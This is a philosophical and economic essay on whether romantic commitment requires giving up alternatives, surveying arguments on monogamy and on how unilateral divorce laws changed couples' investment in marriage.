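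Raz made a related claim about money in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to spend a month away from their husband or wife, though the same people might accept a job that involved a month of travel. Raz didn't think they were confused, because he held that part of being a friend or a spouse is refusing to think of the relationship as having an equivalent in money. On his view, a man who would name a figure for never seeing his friend again is incapable of friendship, rather than mistaken about how much it is worth.

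Raz's claim about price implies only that Ana shouldn't think of Ben as worth a certain amount of something else, such as money. Marco is a person, and people do sometimes choose between friends, for instance when two of them are getting married on the same Saturday. To explain why Ana shouldn't compare Ben with another man, Raz would also need exclusionary reasons.

In "What Good Is Commitment?" (2009), Cheshire Calhoun asks what anyone gains by shutting alternatives out. She treats a commitment as a kind of intention. Someone who merely intends to eat at a certain restaurant will change her mind when she hears of a better one. Someone with a commitment intends to carry on even when it would otherwise be rational to reconsider. Calhoun writes that "commitment entails readiness to engage in a set of refusals". Committed people avoid temptation, suppress feelings that threaten the commitment,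 and resist going over their reasons for it again.

Calhoun considers the usual defences of commitment and finds most of them weaker than they look. One is that nobody would finish a long project without it because something better would always come along, but often nothing better does. Gheaus adds the example of someone well advanced in German who discovers that she would have preferred Russian. She will probably carry on with German, committed or not, because she hates to waste the effort. If Russian attracts her so strongly that she no longer minds the waste, it isn't clear why she shouldn't switch.

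Another defence is that only commitments make a person's life her own creation. Calhoun answers that a commitment to certain values is enough for that, without a commitment to any particular person or project. A meaningful life doesn't require a commitment to a particular person or project either. A woman can spend her time with people she loves, doing work she believes in, and still think she might as well spend it with other people she loves. Calhoun gives a psychological explanation of why people prize commitment. Many of them want a familiar future, and commitment gives them something like a map of it. That is a good reason for them to commit, but it would not persuade somebody who likes surprises.

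### Would love do the job better?

Gheaus agrees with Raz and Calhoun about what commitment involves. A committed wife doesn't ask whether some other man would benefit her more. Others may be richer, better-looking or better with children, but she doesn't treat this as a reason to change husbands. Gheaus thinks, however, that commitment to a spouse is valuable only instrumentally, when it helps two people raise children well or look after each other. It therefore can't redeem a marriage that is abusive or that makes one spouse an accomplice in the other's wrongdoing.

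Commitment also has a drawback, since it partly closes off the future. People who refuse to consider certain possibilities may miss experiences that would have changed them for the better. Gheaus concludes that commitment is worth having only when it secures something that is more important than what people give up and that they could not get without it.

Gheaus thinks they could sometimes get it from love. In her view, almost everyone accepts that a loved person is not fungible. A more desirable man therefore gives Ana no reason to leave Ben as long as she loves him, and her commitment seems superfluous. Gheaus takes her example from *The Thorn Birds*, a 1980s television series. Ralph is a Catholic priest and Maggie marries another man. They promise each other nothing, yet they love each other for most of their lives and occasionally reunite as lovers. However, they never have to live together.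 Gheaus admits that couples who do usually need commitment, because living with anyone for decades is difficult even if no rival appears. She regards commitment as a second-best solution and suggests that it would be wonderful if people could do without it.

Gheaus also suspects that commitment and romantic love suit each other badly. People want their friends to help them out of affection, not obligation. Similarly, she thinks it is more satisfying if your partner loves you spontaneously than if he reminds himself why he fell for you and tries to keep the feeling alive. Ideally, he would be drawn to you if he met you for the first time today. Commitment makes sense for someone learning a language, because much of the value comes from eventually mastering it. Lovers have no such goal, so they lose less by living from one moment to the next. Gheaus thinks these arguments give some support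 to legally recognizing temporary marriage and to letting people divide the rights of marriage among several partners.

Gheaus is right that staying together is not admirable in itself. But love is less of a substitute for commitment than she suggests, since Ana might leave Ben for a job in Lisbon even if he is irreplaceable to her. Gheaus's ideal of love at first sight, renewed daily, is also hard to reconcile with some accounts of why Ben is irreplaceable. Grau thinks it is because of the past he and Ana share. If Ana's love did not depend on that past, it is hard to see why a perfect copy of Ben would not do just as well.

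### Care that doesn't depend on Marco

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) explains how love itself could resist a rival. Pettit starts with care, meaning favouring someone in the ordinary ways, such as cooking for Ben when he is ill or taking his side. He calls care a thin good because it is the same act whatever the motive, so a nurse or a confidence trickster can provide it.

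Love also requires Ana to provide care robustly, which means she provides it as things are and would still provide it if they were different. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen adores Jack Worthing while she believes his name is Ernest. Pettit doubts that this is love, because her devotion seems to depend only on the name.

Nobody cares for another person in every conceivable situation, so Pettit sets three limits on which situations count. First, something must call for the care. Ana doesn't have to comfort Ben over a dog's death if the dog is alive. Second, the reasons of love must outweigh the competing reasons, so she doesn't have to comfort him if that would mean seriously injuring a stranger. Third, she must still be disposed to care for him, so the fact that they might have drifted apart five years ago is no evidence against her love now. On Pettit's account,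 Ana loves Ben if she cares for him now and would still do so in every situation that remains.

Whether she loves Ben therefore depends partly on what would happen if circumstances were different. Someone watching them on a quiet evening, when Ben is good company and she has nowhere else to be, could not tell whether she loves him or merely finds him convenient. The difference would show only if Ben lost his job or Marco came to the door.

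Pettit thinks Ben has reason to care what Ana would do if a better prospect appeared, even if one probably never will. People want a vaccine because it makes a disease less likely, so they want it less when the disease is rare. Pettit thinks dangers that depend on another person's will are different. If Ana looks after Ben only because a better prospect is unlikely, he is at the mercy of what she would decide if one appeared. If she loves him, she doesn't consider his weight or his job, or calculate whether she could do better. Like Raz and Calhoun, Pettit thinks the alternatives can remain as long as nobody weighs them.

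Benjamin Ferguson objects, among other things, that Ben is still at Ana's mercy if she can drop her disposition whenever she likes. He also points out that people value being in love although it usually leaves them more vulnerable, which suggests that they don't value it for protection. Pettit replies that he never said people fall in love for safety. He compares love to a promise. It is good to have a promise kept once someone has made it, but that is no reason to want the promise in the first place. He adds that a disposition can protect Ben more without protecting him completely.

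Ferguson's other objections are about what counts as love. Suppose a man looks after a rich woman devotedly because he hopes to inherit her money. If she lost it, his disposition to care for her would disappear. But Pettit counts only situations in which the disposition remains, so the man cares for her in every situation that counts, and seems to love her. Ferguson raises a similar problem with a bad haircut. A man fails Pettit's test if the haircut merely stops him from acting on a disposition he still has, but he may pass if it destroys the disposition altogether, and the more fickle man would then count as the better lover.

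Ferguson would keep robustness but give it a smaller role. He distinguishes an act of love from being in love. Ana performs an act of love when she cares for Ben for the right reasons, even if a bad haircut would have put her off. She is in love with him if she would perform such acts in a large enough proportion of the situations that call for them. The proportion required varies with context and culture, and being in love becomes a matter of degree. She can also be in love before she has had any occasion to act on it, which Pettit's definition doesn't allow.

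Suppose that Ana stays with Ben only because nobody better has appeared. In the situation where Marco knocks, Ben still needs looking after, and Marco's charm is hardly the kind of reason that should outweigh love. So she fails Pettit's test, unless Marco's arrival destroys her disposition and so puts that situation outside the range the test covers. Pettit's reply would be that it doesn't, since he says that the man who wants the inheritance keeps his disposition to sponge even after the money has gone. In the same way, Ana has always had a disposition to be with the best man available, and she would be acting on it if she left with Marco. So she has given Ben care and not love, even if Marco never comes and she nurses Ben through his last illness. Ferguson would reach the same conclusion more directly, since the lack of anyone better is the wrong reason for looking after a husband.

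Getting rid of Marco wouldn't turn her care into love. A man who moved his wife to an island to keep her away from rivals might have her company for life and never learn whether she loved him. Inviting Marco round wouldn't help either, because Pettit's test concerns situations that could arise whether or not a rival exists now. A real rival would only provide evidence about her love, and a couple might reasonably prefer not to seek it.

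Pettit also says that a loving disposition need not be very stable over time. Ana could love Ben fully today, with no thought of what else she might have, but no longer love him by next spring. Moller worries about this danger. Love as Pettit describes it would hold even if present circumstances were different in many ways, but people who want some assurance about the future still have a use for commitment.

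### Friends who would leave

Pettit lets other reasons outweigh the reasons of love, which raises the question of how many such exceptions a relationship can survive. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley discuss a version of this problem in "Indirect Consequentialism, Friendship, and the Problem of Alienation" (1995). Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results overall. Someone who asked before every visit to a friend whether she could do more good elsewhere would be a poor friend. A subtler consequentialist visits out of affection and doesn't calculate, but she would end the friendship if it no longer produced the best results.

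Cocking and Oakley argue that she is still not a full friend, because whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on what would make a person end it, not just on how she feels during the visit. Her friendship continues only under a condition that has little to do with her friend.

But every sane friendship has some condition under which a person would reconsider it. A man who stayed devoted to a friend after the friend began beating his children would not be a better friend than other people, and there would probably be something wrong with him. Gheaus calls commitment blind when nothing could make a person reconsider it, and few would recommend that. So having such a condition doesn't by itself mean that someone isn't committed.

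Cocking and Oakley can answer that the kind of condition matters. Cruelty concerns how the friend has behaved. The consequentialist would leave a friend who had done nothing wrong, simply because strangers now had more need of her time. This difference is real, but it doesn't quite separate the conditions a good friend could have from those she couldn't. Imagine a woman who would move away from her closest friend and let the friendship go if her daughter's health depended on it. She too would be leaving a blameless friend for a reason outside the friendship, and she may be an excellent friend.

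What matters more, I would suggest to anyone in Ana's position, is how easily the condition comes to be met.

A child's illness is an emergency, but a better use of one's time or slightly better company turns up most weeks. A person who would end a friendship for reasons like these has to keep watching for them, so she is always reassessing whether to keep her friend.

In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review with the same title as Pettit's book, Hurley raises a similar objection to Pettit, who is himself a consequentialist. Pettit compares a good person to a cowboy who lets the herd find its own way and steps in only when an animal strays. The good person acts from love or honesty, and turns to the general principle of doing the most good only when something seems to be going wrong. Hurley replies that someone who sets honesty aside whenever it falls short of the best result isn't honest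 at all. Pettit thinks every theory of right action has this problem. Hurley doubts it, since on some theories acting rightly simply is acting virtuously, so no further principle is needed in reserve.

So Cocking and Oakley are right about conditions for leaving that almost anything could trigger, but wrong if they mean all conditions. Someone can be a full friend or partner and still be prepared to leave if the other person hits them, but not if someone better comes along. Being prepared to leave for a career falls somewhere in between, so Ana and Ben should discuss it before he buys the house.

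### Staying when you could go

If commitment only meant not weighing alternatives, Ana would never have to choose Ben over anyone. Hurley imagines a stranger who has been conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him in all circumstances, perhaps more reliably than his friends do. Hurley might be glad of the help, but he wouldn't think he had gained a friend. Sven Nyholm, another of Pettit's critics, adds that people want someone to love them freely, and would take little comfort in a disposition that overrode their partner's will. These objections make it attractive to say that Ana should have alternatives and decline them.

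In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang gives the will a central role in commitment. Suppose you have been seeing Harry casually, and he is in hospital, too heavily sedated to notice much. His bedpan is full and there is no nurse in sight. You may reasonably think emptying it is the nurses' job. If you were committed to him, you might seem to have a reason to empty it yourself. Chang argues that this new reason can't come from a belief that Harry is special or from a desire for his happiness, because you can decide to commit to someone but can't simply decide to believe or want something. It can't come from an intention either, since intending to cut off your thumb gives you no reason to cut it off.

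Chang answers that you have willed Harry's interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to making up a word and stipulating what it means. Unlike a promise, it doesn't require Harry to know about it. In the films she has in mind, a carefree bachelor suddenly resolves that a certain woman is the one, just before she boards a plane. The vows come later, at the wedding, and would seem empty without that resolution.

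This power works only where a person's other reasons run out. That happens when they favour one option without settling by how much, or when the options are "on a par", which for Chang means that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. When options are on a par, a willed reason can settle the choice, but it can never reverse the result when the other reasons already favour one option. Chang imagines a cancer researcher on the verge of a vaccine, whose work would suffer if she had surgery. She has most reason to keep her kidneys, even if she commits to Harry.

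Chang's account helps explain why Ana shouldn't exchange Ben for Marco if both are good enough, a question Van Fossen left open. On Chang's view, if the two men are on a par, Ana can commit to Ben and thereby give herself more reason to stay with him. Marco was also a reasonable choice, but she declined him. Chang also says that committing can involve deciding to stop deliberating about whether someone is the one. So declining an alternative and not weighing it may be stages of the same commitment, in which Ana turns Marco down once and afterwards leaves him out of her plans.

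But Ana can also stop willing her commitment to Ben. Chang accepts this, and says that people sometimes call it falling out of love. She points out that there may still be strong reasons to stay, because the original reasons for committing may remain and the other person will have come to rely on the relationship. Those reasons, however, don't come from the act of will itself, which does little to keep Ana with Ben once she is tired of him. Chang's view also has a consequence that is harder to accept, which is that a woman who has committed to a violent husband has less reason to leave him than she would have had otherwise, though she still has most reason to leave. Gheaus would say that the commitment gives this woman no reason to stay, and she seems right.

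Healey places more of the commitment between the two people. He treats breaking up as a power to change what two people owe each other by saying so, and compares it to signing a consent form, which changes what a surgeon may do. In his example, Jamie tells Fred after fifteen years that she wants to break up. If Fred had only heard from a friend that Jamie meant to leave, they would still have been a couple with serious problems and some obligation to work on them. Once Jamie tells him herself, that obligation lapses and they have to start separating their lives.

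Either member of a couple can end the relationship with a sentence, which seems at odds with their being committed. Part of Healey's answer is that some of their duties would outlast the break-up. While the relationship lasts, they have an open-ended duty to care for each other and reasons to do what keeps the relationship going, and they plan on the assumption that it will continue. If Fred and Jamie break up and Fred goes into hospital soon afterwards, with his family living out of town, Jamie has a special reason to help him. She would have it even if Fred had been relieved to part, so it isn't only compensation for hurting him. Healey thinks that if either of them could walk away at any time owing nothing, their relationship would lack some of the value of commitment, even if neither ever considered doing so. To this limited extent, he agrees that commitment requires the absence of an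 alternative, namely an instant and complete exit.

Healey also argues that being able to leave makes the relationship better, because people value a partner who stays when she could go. He would value his own relationship less, and differently, if his partner believed that she was inescapably bound to him. Following the philosopher Andrea Westlund, he says that couples who can leave are constantly reaffirming their commitment. He doesn't rest his argument on autonomy alone, since two people could freely agree to bind themselves for life. The introduction of divorce may have deprived marriage of the value of an irrevocable bond, but it added another kind of value.

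This is the most persuasive defence of open alternatives so far, but it requires only that a partner be able to leave. Fred can value Jamie's staying even if her only alternative was a rented flat. She doesn't need to have another man available, and much of what Healey says about commitment counts against keeping one available. Nor can reaffirming a commitment mean reconsidering it every morning, since he thinks a partner who suggested separating at the first sign of trouble would not be committed. Like Raz, he holds that committed people have reasons to disregard certain other reasons. For example, if a couple are sexually exclusive, a new acquaintance's attractiveness gives neither partner a reason to sleep with them. The rest of his account would apply equally well to a couple who were not sexually exclusive.

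## Must a relationship be exclusive to have its value?

A mother who has a second son can still love the first, though neither boy could replace the other. In *Valentine's Day Special*, a collection of short pieces by Clardy, Jollimore and colleagues, Nora Kreft says that a person can likewise fall in love with someone new and still love her first partner, as long as she isn't willing to exchange him for someone like him.

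Ben could therefore accept everything philosophers have said about why nobody can replace him and still have no argument against Ana's seeing Marco on Thursdays. If he wants exclusivity, he needs a further reason. Giving up Marco might be part of what makes Ana's relationship with Ben good, so that the relationship would be worth less if she saw both men. It might only be a sign of how much she values Ben. Or a close relationship might usually require it, because she has too few evenings for two men.

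### Lovers and friends

Chalmers (2018), in *Is Monogamy Morally Permissible?*, argues that couples have no good enough reason to forbid each other from having other lovers. He imagines a couple who have agreed that neither may have any other friends. If one of them makes a friend, the other will withdraw affection and may end the relationship. Most people would find this troubling, because friendship is an important good and someone who loves you shouldn't penalize you for having it. Sex and romance are important goods too, so Chalmers concludes that forbidding other lovers is the same kind of wrong, unless somebody can find a relevant difference.

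He counts a couple who never meet anyone else they like as non-monogamous, as long as neither would object in principle if the other did, so he isn't telling anyone to have several partners. He also accepts that couples have a right to be monogamous, though he thinks they would be wrong to use it.

Giving up friends would be far harder than giving up other lovers. A person would have to avoid laughing too much with colleagues and refuse help from the neighbours. Chalmers grants this, but replies that lying doesn't become permissible just because assault is worse. York (2019), in *Why Monogamy is Morally Permissible*, answers that a benefit can be large enough to justify a light restriction but not a heavy one. If exclusivity gives a couple more time together, that might be a good reason to give up other lovers but not to give up all one's friends. York is right, and this weakens several of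 the arguments in which Chalmers rejects a defence of monogamy because it would also count in favour of banning friends.

York returned to the dispute in *A Couple (of) Reasons in Favor of Monogamy* (2023), where he questions what counts as "forbidding". Some people threaten to punish a partner who strays, while others just no longer want to stay. In York's example, Katy finds Ryan packing for a week's trial as a penguin counter in Antarctica. He knows she couldn't join him if he took the job, because her mother depends on her. Katy isn't entitled to cut up his plane ticket, but York doubts that she has to remain as committed to Ryan as before, and he thinks the same would be true if Ryan were going on a date.

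On this view, Ben is keeping his own freedom to leave more than he is restricting Ana. Chalmers could answer that Ben should try to overcome his reaction if it has no good basis. A man who becomes distant whenever his wife wears a lipstick he dislikes ought to try to change that reaction, even if he never means to punish her. So York's point about leaving makes monogamy look less like control, but Ben still needs a good reason to mind about Marco.

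### Only so many evenings

The most practical reason for exclusivity is that time and energy are limited. Chalmers replies that this doesn't set the limit at one partner, since the same limits apply to friendship and people still have more than one friend. Ana also spends time away from Ben at choir practice, and he doesn't complain.

In response to the objection that love may be more draining than choir practice, Chalmers imagines two acquaintances who occasionally sleep together and gradually become close friends. Close friendships usually give people energy, and he says a close friendship that includes sex is simply a romance. If romances exhaust people, he suspects it is because monogamous couples expect one person to meet all their needs.

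York thinks romance tends to be demanding, even if it doesn't have to be. His evidence is thin, coming largely from an online forum where polyamorous people, who are open to several loving relationships at once, describe being worn out. His example about moving is more convincing. Jack wants a long-term future with both Babette and Murray, and Murray has to relocate to Chengdu. A monogamous man whose partner is posted abroad may also have a hard decision, but he doesn't have to choose between two people he hoped to grow old with. Ana's move to Ben's town would be much more difficult if she had a second partner in the city.

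Aristotle gave the classic version of this argument, applied to friends, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought the best friendships were between good people who love each other for their character, and that nobody could have many of them. Such friends need to know each other for a long time and spend their days together, which a person can't do with many people. His friends would also have to get on with one another, and he might be celebrating with one when he ought to be grieving with another. Aristotle compared the number of friends to the size of a city. Ten people are too few to make a city and a hundred thousand are too many, but there is no single right number in between. He advised having as many friends as one can share a life with.

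Scarce attention supports having few close relationships, perhaps three or four, and having only one partner when two people are raising small children or are otherwise stretched. But the same argument applies to things that aren't relationships. Justin Clardy, in the same collection as Kreft, describes Mal, who is so absorbed in a dissertation that Issa gets no sympathy after a bad day. Their intimacy suffers although no third person is involved. If Ben cared only about evenings, he should mind a dissertation as much as he minds Marco. Most people in his position wouldn't, which suggests that they care about something else too.

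We can test this by imagining that Ana had forty hours in every day and could see Marco without taking any time from Ben. If she had to give up Marco only because her time was limited, Ben would no longer have a reason to object. If he would still object, he must think that sharing her love changes it.

### What sharing might change

Aristotle seems to have believed that erotic love must be exclusive to have its value. He described it as an excess of feeling that people naturally have for only one person. Michel de Montaigne believed the same about friendship in his essay "Of Friendship" (1580), where he remembered Étienne de La Boétie, a fellow magistrate who had died in 1563. Montaigne allowed that people can divide ordinary friendships, loving one man for his good looks and another for his generosity. But he thought a friendship that takes over the whole soul couldn't be shared with a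 second friend. He asked which friend you would run to if two called for help at the same moment, and what you would do if one told you a secret that the other needed to know. He thought the secret would be no problem with a single friend, because telling him is like telling yourself. He wrote that each friend gives himself so completely that he has nothing left for anyone else.

Montaigne's example of two friends who call for help at once doesn't show that friendship must be exclusive. A mother whose two sons both call for help faces the same choice, and nobody concludes that she loves either of them less than fully. She lacks time, as does Aristotle's man with many friends. Montaigne's claim that a friend gives his whole self is different, because more time wouldn't let him give it to a second friend. Taken literally, though, the claim would leave a man with nothing to give his children.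 It is better as a description of how one friendship felt to Montaigne in mourning than as an account of what friendship requires.

His worry about secrets is more useful, and a version of it appears in York's first article. Suppose you spent last night doing something important and private with your lover Nia, and your other lover, Sofia, asks what you did. Chalmers, assuming that this was sex, replied in 2022 that you could tell Sofia it happened and mention any health risk, and that leaving out the details would show respect for Nia and no lack of trust in Sofia. York answers that he was thinking of something more like a conversation. The trouble, in his view, isn't a lack of trust but that Sofia knows you slightly less well if you keep from her a conversation that meant a great deal to you. He is probably right, but the loss need not be serious. A psychotherapist can have a close marriage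 even though she never tells her husband what her patients say.

Chalmers thinks people confuse two meanings of "special" when they say, as many do, that exclusivity makes a relationship special. "Special seating" is reserved for somebody, and in that sense a monogamous relationship is special by definition. If "special" means highly valuable, he sees no reason why exclusivity should make a relationship more special, since a first child is no less special after the birth of a second.

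According to York, Natasha McKeever (2015) argues that lovers build and celebrate a shared identity partly by doing some things only with each other, and that sex is an obvious choice because it matters so much. York compares this to private jokes between friends. He also borrows an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who made up a funny dance with his spouse and would consider it a breach of intimacy if their friends started doing it against his wishes.

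The dance example also helps answer an objection from Hallie Liberto, who thinks that people who value a partner more because nobody else has access to him treat him as an object. Nguyen and his spouse share a dance without owning each other, and York thinks that a sensible monogamous couple regard sex in the same way.

For such a couple, giving up other lovers is part of what makes the relationship valuable, because a private dance stops being private if everybody does it. York concedes that a couple could choose to keep something other than sex private, and imagines a society in which people share sex freely but friendship is rare and intimate. There, a ban on other friends might seem normal and a ban on other lovers outrageous. Ana and Ben live in a society where sex usually has this role, which gives them a reason to reserve it for each other, though not every couple would have that reason.

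*Should Non-Monogamy Be Consensual?* (Briggs 2025) quotes Bryan Weaver and Fiona Woollard's (2008) conditions for when spouses may hold each other to monogamy. The spouses must treat all sexual activity as having a special significance, the marriage must meet their needs for erotic love, and it must matter enough to justify restrictions that protect it. A casual affair would then deny what sex means in the marriage, even if it took up no time and nobody fell in love. On this account, the couple use exclusivity to protect a relationship that is already valuable.

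York's later article suggests that exclusivity can also be a sign that someone sees something distinctive in you. In its example, the musician Beck hears you playing the guitar at a party and invites you to play on his next album. At the studio, you might find only Beck, or you might find a hundred other guitarists he met at parties. Most people would be disappointed to find the others. Being the only one invited suggests that Beck heard something in your playing that he couldn't get from just anyone.

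But being Beck's only guitarist suggests that you are special only if he was free to ask others. York admits that you would have no reason to feel special if you had refused to let Beck invite anyone else, but he replies that monogamy is usually more like a case in which Beck had always meant to choose one guitarist. Even so, exclusivity may become weaker evidence because, as Lyn Alison Radke points out, monogamy makes the original choice harder to reverse as the years pass. York answers that medicine is still a doctor's chosen career after ten years. That is true, but the fact that she hasn't quit is weaker evidence that she would choose it again. Ben learns something about what Ana wants if she turns Marco down this spring, but he will learn less from her fidelity in twenty years if leaving would ruin her.

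### Jealousy and trading up

Probably the most popular defence of monogamy is that it limits jealousy. Chalmers compares this solution to a couple who envy each other's success at work and agree to produce only mediocre work. He thinks they should deal with the envy instead. He also thinks monogamy makes jealousy worse. If Ana is in a monogamous relationship with Ben and becomes interested in Marco, she can openly pursue Marco only by leaving Ben, so every attractive acquaintance is a possible replacement for Ben. If she were free to see both men, Marco would not have to take Ben's place.

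This is Chalmers's best argument, but it only partly succeeds. As York says, Ana would still have to decide where to live and with whom to spend most of her time, and Marco could gradually push Ben out. New relationships also create expectations that nobody planned. A man who comforts a new lover after she describes a traumatic memory gives her reason to rely on him, and he may not know how much support she will need.

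Sexual exclusivity would not remove this danger either. According to Clardy, an emotional affair is a closeness that resembles a romance, reduces the intimacy of the existing one, and leads someone to consider a romantic commitment to the outsider. In such an affair, "we think of the other person as some kind of substitute". Close friends may know each other just as well without thinking of each other that way. So Ana could be sexually faithful to Ben for years and still be considering Marco as his replacement.

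The evidence on whether open relationships reduce jealousy is poor. Chalmers cites a review that reported less jealousy among people in consensually non-monogamous relationships. York traced the claim to two studies. One included only fifteen people from a utopian community in San Francisco, and the other relied on swingers who perceived themselves as less jealous than other people. People who are seldom jealous may also be more likely to choose open relationships.

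Chalmers finds it unsettling that anyone would hope his partner never meets someone who would make her happier. If she does meet someone like that, love should make her partner want what is best for her, however much it hurts. York applies this reasoning to the person who leaves. A man who leaves his wife for a better match, and consoles himself that a loving wife would want this for him, doesn't seem to have been committed to her. In 2022 Chalmers proposed that healthily committed people don't normally compare their partners with others, but may do so when they have to choose between staying and exploring a relationship with someone just as compatible. York wonders whether people are still committed at all if the chance of a relationship with someone just as compatible is enough to make them reconsider staying.

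York has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he defends commitment, not exclusivity, and he accepts that many polyamorous people lead committed lives.

### Choosing it or assuming it

Briggs accepts that promises of exclusivity help some people to trust a partner, mark the relationship as special or manage jealousy, but objects to expecting such promises from everyone. Briggs compares them to an agreement that one partner will kneel to serve the other coffee every morning. Some couples would find this intimate, but it would be a bad rule to apply to every couple. Briggs also cites a study in which most of the heterosexual participants had taken monogamy for granted in their own marriages and never discussed it, although some said they would divorce if their spouse wanted to open the relationship.

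McKeever, as Briggs summarizes her, thinks this default is bad even for people suited to monogamy, because it leads them to assume exclusivity instead of deciding on it. If Ana gives up Marco only because that is what people do when they marry, Ben can't tell much about how she feels from her doing so. McKeever also thinks the emphasis on sex distracts couples from other ways of letting each other down, such as keeping secrets or never having time to talk.

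Ana and Ben would do better to discuss what they want from exclusivity before they promise it. If Ben mainly wants more of Ana's time, a rule about sex is an indirect way to get it. If they want something that belongs only to the two of them, they have to agree on what that is, and it need not rule out having Marco to dinner. York's defence also assumes that either partner can leave if the other breaks the agreement. Katy can withdraw from Ryan when he goes to Antarctica. If she depended on his income and had nowhere else to live, she would have to put up with both his absence and his dating other people.

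## How does the possibility of leaving change what partners do?

Economists have studied partners who can't afford to leave, like Katy if she lived on Ryan's income, and partners who may be left, like Ben, who is about to buy a house. They ask how much people put into a relationship that either partner can end, and how people treat a partner who could leave. Most of their evidence comes from changes in American divorce law, which states made at different times.

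### What Ben might hold back

A relationship-specific investment is time, money or sacrifice that brings a benefit only if the relationship lasts. If Ben learns Hungarian to talk to Ana's grandmother, he will have little use for it after a break-up, whereas learning to drive would stay useful whoever he lived with. Many investments fall in between. Ben could sell the house, but he would have to pay an agent and a lawyer, and a buyer might not want the darkroom he built for Ana. The economist Gary Becker called children the most obvious example of a relationship-specific investment, and parents who separate usually see less of their children.

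The odds of staying together affect whether it is worth investing in a relationship. Suppose Ana and Ben can each invest 4 units in theirs. Each gets 6 units back if they stay together and nothing if they part. If they have a 90% chance of staying together, the return averages 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so each gains 1.4 on average by investing. Then Ana starts looking for someone better, and the chance falls to 60%. The average return is now 3.6, so each would expect to lose 0.4 by investing, and neither does. With these numbers, investing is worthwhile only if the chance of staying together is better than two in three.

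Searching also benefits Ana, since she may meet a man she would be happier with. If that prospect is worth 0.5 to her, she is still 0.9 worse off, because she gave up 1.4 to get it. Ben is 1.4 worse off. Together they have lost 2.8 and gained 0.5 by keeping the alternative open.

If searching were instead worth 2 to Ana, she would gain 0.6 overall and Ben would still lose 1.4. Ben should fear this case more, because Ana would have no selfish reason to stop. The benefit to her would exceed their combined loss only if it were more than 2.8, which might be true if they were badly suited from the start.

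The damage in this example comes from the relationship being less likely to last. If Ana can leave at a month's notice but doesn't want to, the chance of it lasting stays at 90% and both of them invest. But Ben can't observe that chance directly, and he may take the short lease as a sign of what she intends.

Ben might also hold back because he can't be sure that Ana will share the proceeds. *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital* (Stevenson, 2006) gives the example of couples who take turns to study. A wife works to put her husband through law school, and he promises to support her when she retrains. By the time he qualifies, she has already paid, and he can break the promise or leave. If she foresees this, she may decide not to pay. Stevenson also says that some couples may invest more when leaving is easy, because a house or a child will make them less willing to leave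 later. But this wouldn't help the wife who pays the law school fees, because her investment gives only her a reason to stay.

### Looking because the other might be looking

Ana may search, even though searching leaves her worse off, because she expects Ben to search. *Unstable Relationships* (Burdett, Imai and Wright, 2004) analyses people who look for a partner, such as an employer or a spouse, and may keep looking after they have found one. People are less inclined to look if they get more out of their present match or if it is more stable. When one partner looks, the match becomes less stable, so the other has less to lose by looking too. Each may then search because the other might leave, which creates the instability they feared.

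The invented numbers have the same structure. If Ana is sure that Ben isn't looking, she does best by not looking either, and gains 1.4. If she believes he is looking, she expects their chance of lasting to be at most 60% whatever she does, so investing is no longer worthwhile and she does better by looking, which gains her 0.5. Ben can reason the same way. So of two equally well-suited couples, one could end up with neither partner looking and each gaining 1.4, and the other with both looking and each gaining 0.5. Each partner in the second couple is making the best choice given what the other is doing, so neither can improve things alone.

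Burdett and colleagues found that their models can have a continuum of such self-sustaining outcomes. *Unstable Relationships* reports that in any of them, people tend to change partners more often than is efficient. As Ana's case suggests, one reason may be that someone deciding whether to look considers what she might gain but has no selfish reason to consider what her partner will lose.

This is a result about models, and Burdett and colleagues compared their model with data on jobs. The model accounted for between half and two-thirds of the moves that workers reported from one job to another. Looking for another job is not much like looking for another partner, but the model does suggest a use for commitment that the philosophical accounts mention only in passing. Ana's refusal to weigh Marco against Ben is useful to Ben because he has to decide about the house now. He needs only a good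 reason to believe that she isn't looking, not a commitment that binds her for life, and she needs the same from him.

### Newlyweds under the new divorce laws

Before the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only if both spouses agreed or one proved that the other had done something wrong. Spouses who both wanted to part often invented the adultery or cruelty that courts required. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Many other states adopted this rule, which economists call unilateral divorce, during the 1970s.

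Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare changes in states that reformed with changes in states that didn't. If divorces rose by 2 per thousand in the reforming states and by 1.5 per thousand in the others, the estimated effect is an increase of 0.5 per thousand. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform.

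*Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) uses divorce rates from 1958 to 1998 to estimate the effect of unilateral divorce laws. The laws added about 0.3 divorces a year per thousand people for the first seven years, by this estimate. The effect then reversed, and the rate eventually settled about 0.4 below what it would otherwise have been. The national rate rose from about three per thousand in the late 1960s to more than five by 1980, so the laws explain little of the rise. Abadie and colleagues suggest that couples whom the old law had held together separated first, leaving fewer unhappy marriages to end later. They weight each state by its population, and they note that other researchers got different results without doing so.

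Stevenson used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to study how couples behaved in the first two years of a first marriage. She compared states that introduced unilateral divorce between the censuses with states that already had it in 1970 or still lacked it in 1980. She chose newlyweds because they have had little time to divorce. Easier divorce may end bad marriages sooner, which would make the remaining marriages look more committed even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

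The table gives Stevenson's estimates after she adjusted for such things as the couples' age and race and the state's rules on dividing property.

| Newlywed couples | Share of all newlyweds | Change under unilateral divorce |
|---|---|---|
| One works while the other studies | 10% | down 0.9 percentage points |
| Both work full-time | 25% | up 2.0 points |
| The wife has a job | 52% | up 2.4 points |
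| They have a child | 31% | down 2.4 points |
| They own their home | 31% | no clear change |

Supporting a spouse through school fell by about a tenth. This is probably the clearest result, because the supporter pays now in return for a promise about the future. The rise in couples with two full-time jobs also fits the theory, because a wife who gives up paid work to run the household makes a relationship-specific investment: she loses experience that another employer would pay for. The result for children is less certain. Without the adjustments, the fall was only 0.8 points and could have been due to chance. Easier divorce also seems to have encouraged couples who were already expecting a baby to try marriage, which makes the total harder to interpret. When Stevenson counted only children conceived after the wedding, she found a fall even without the adjustments.

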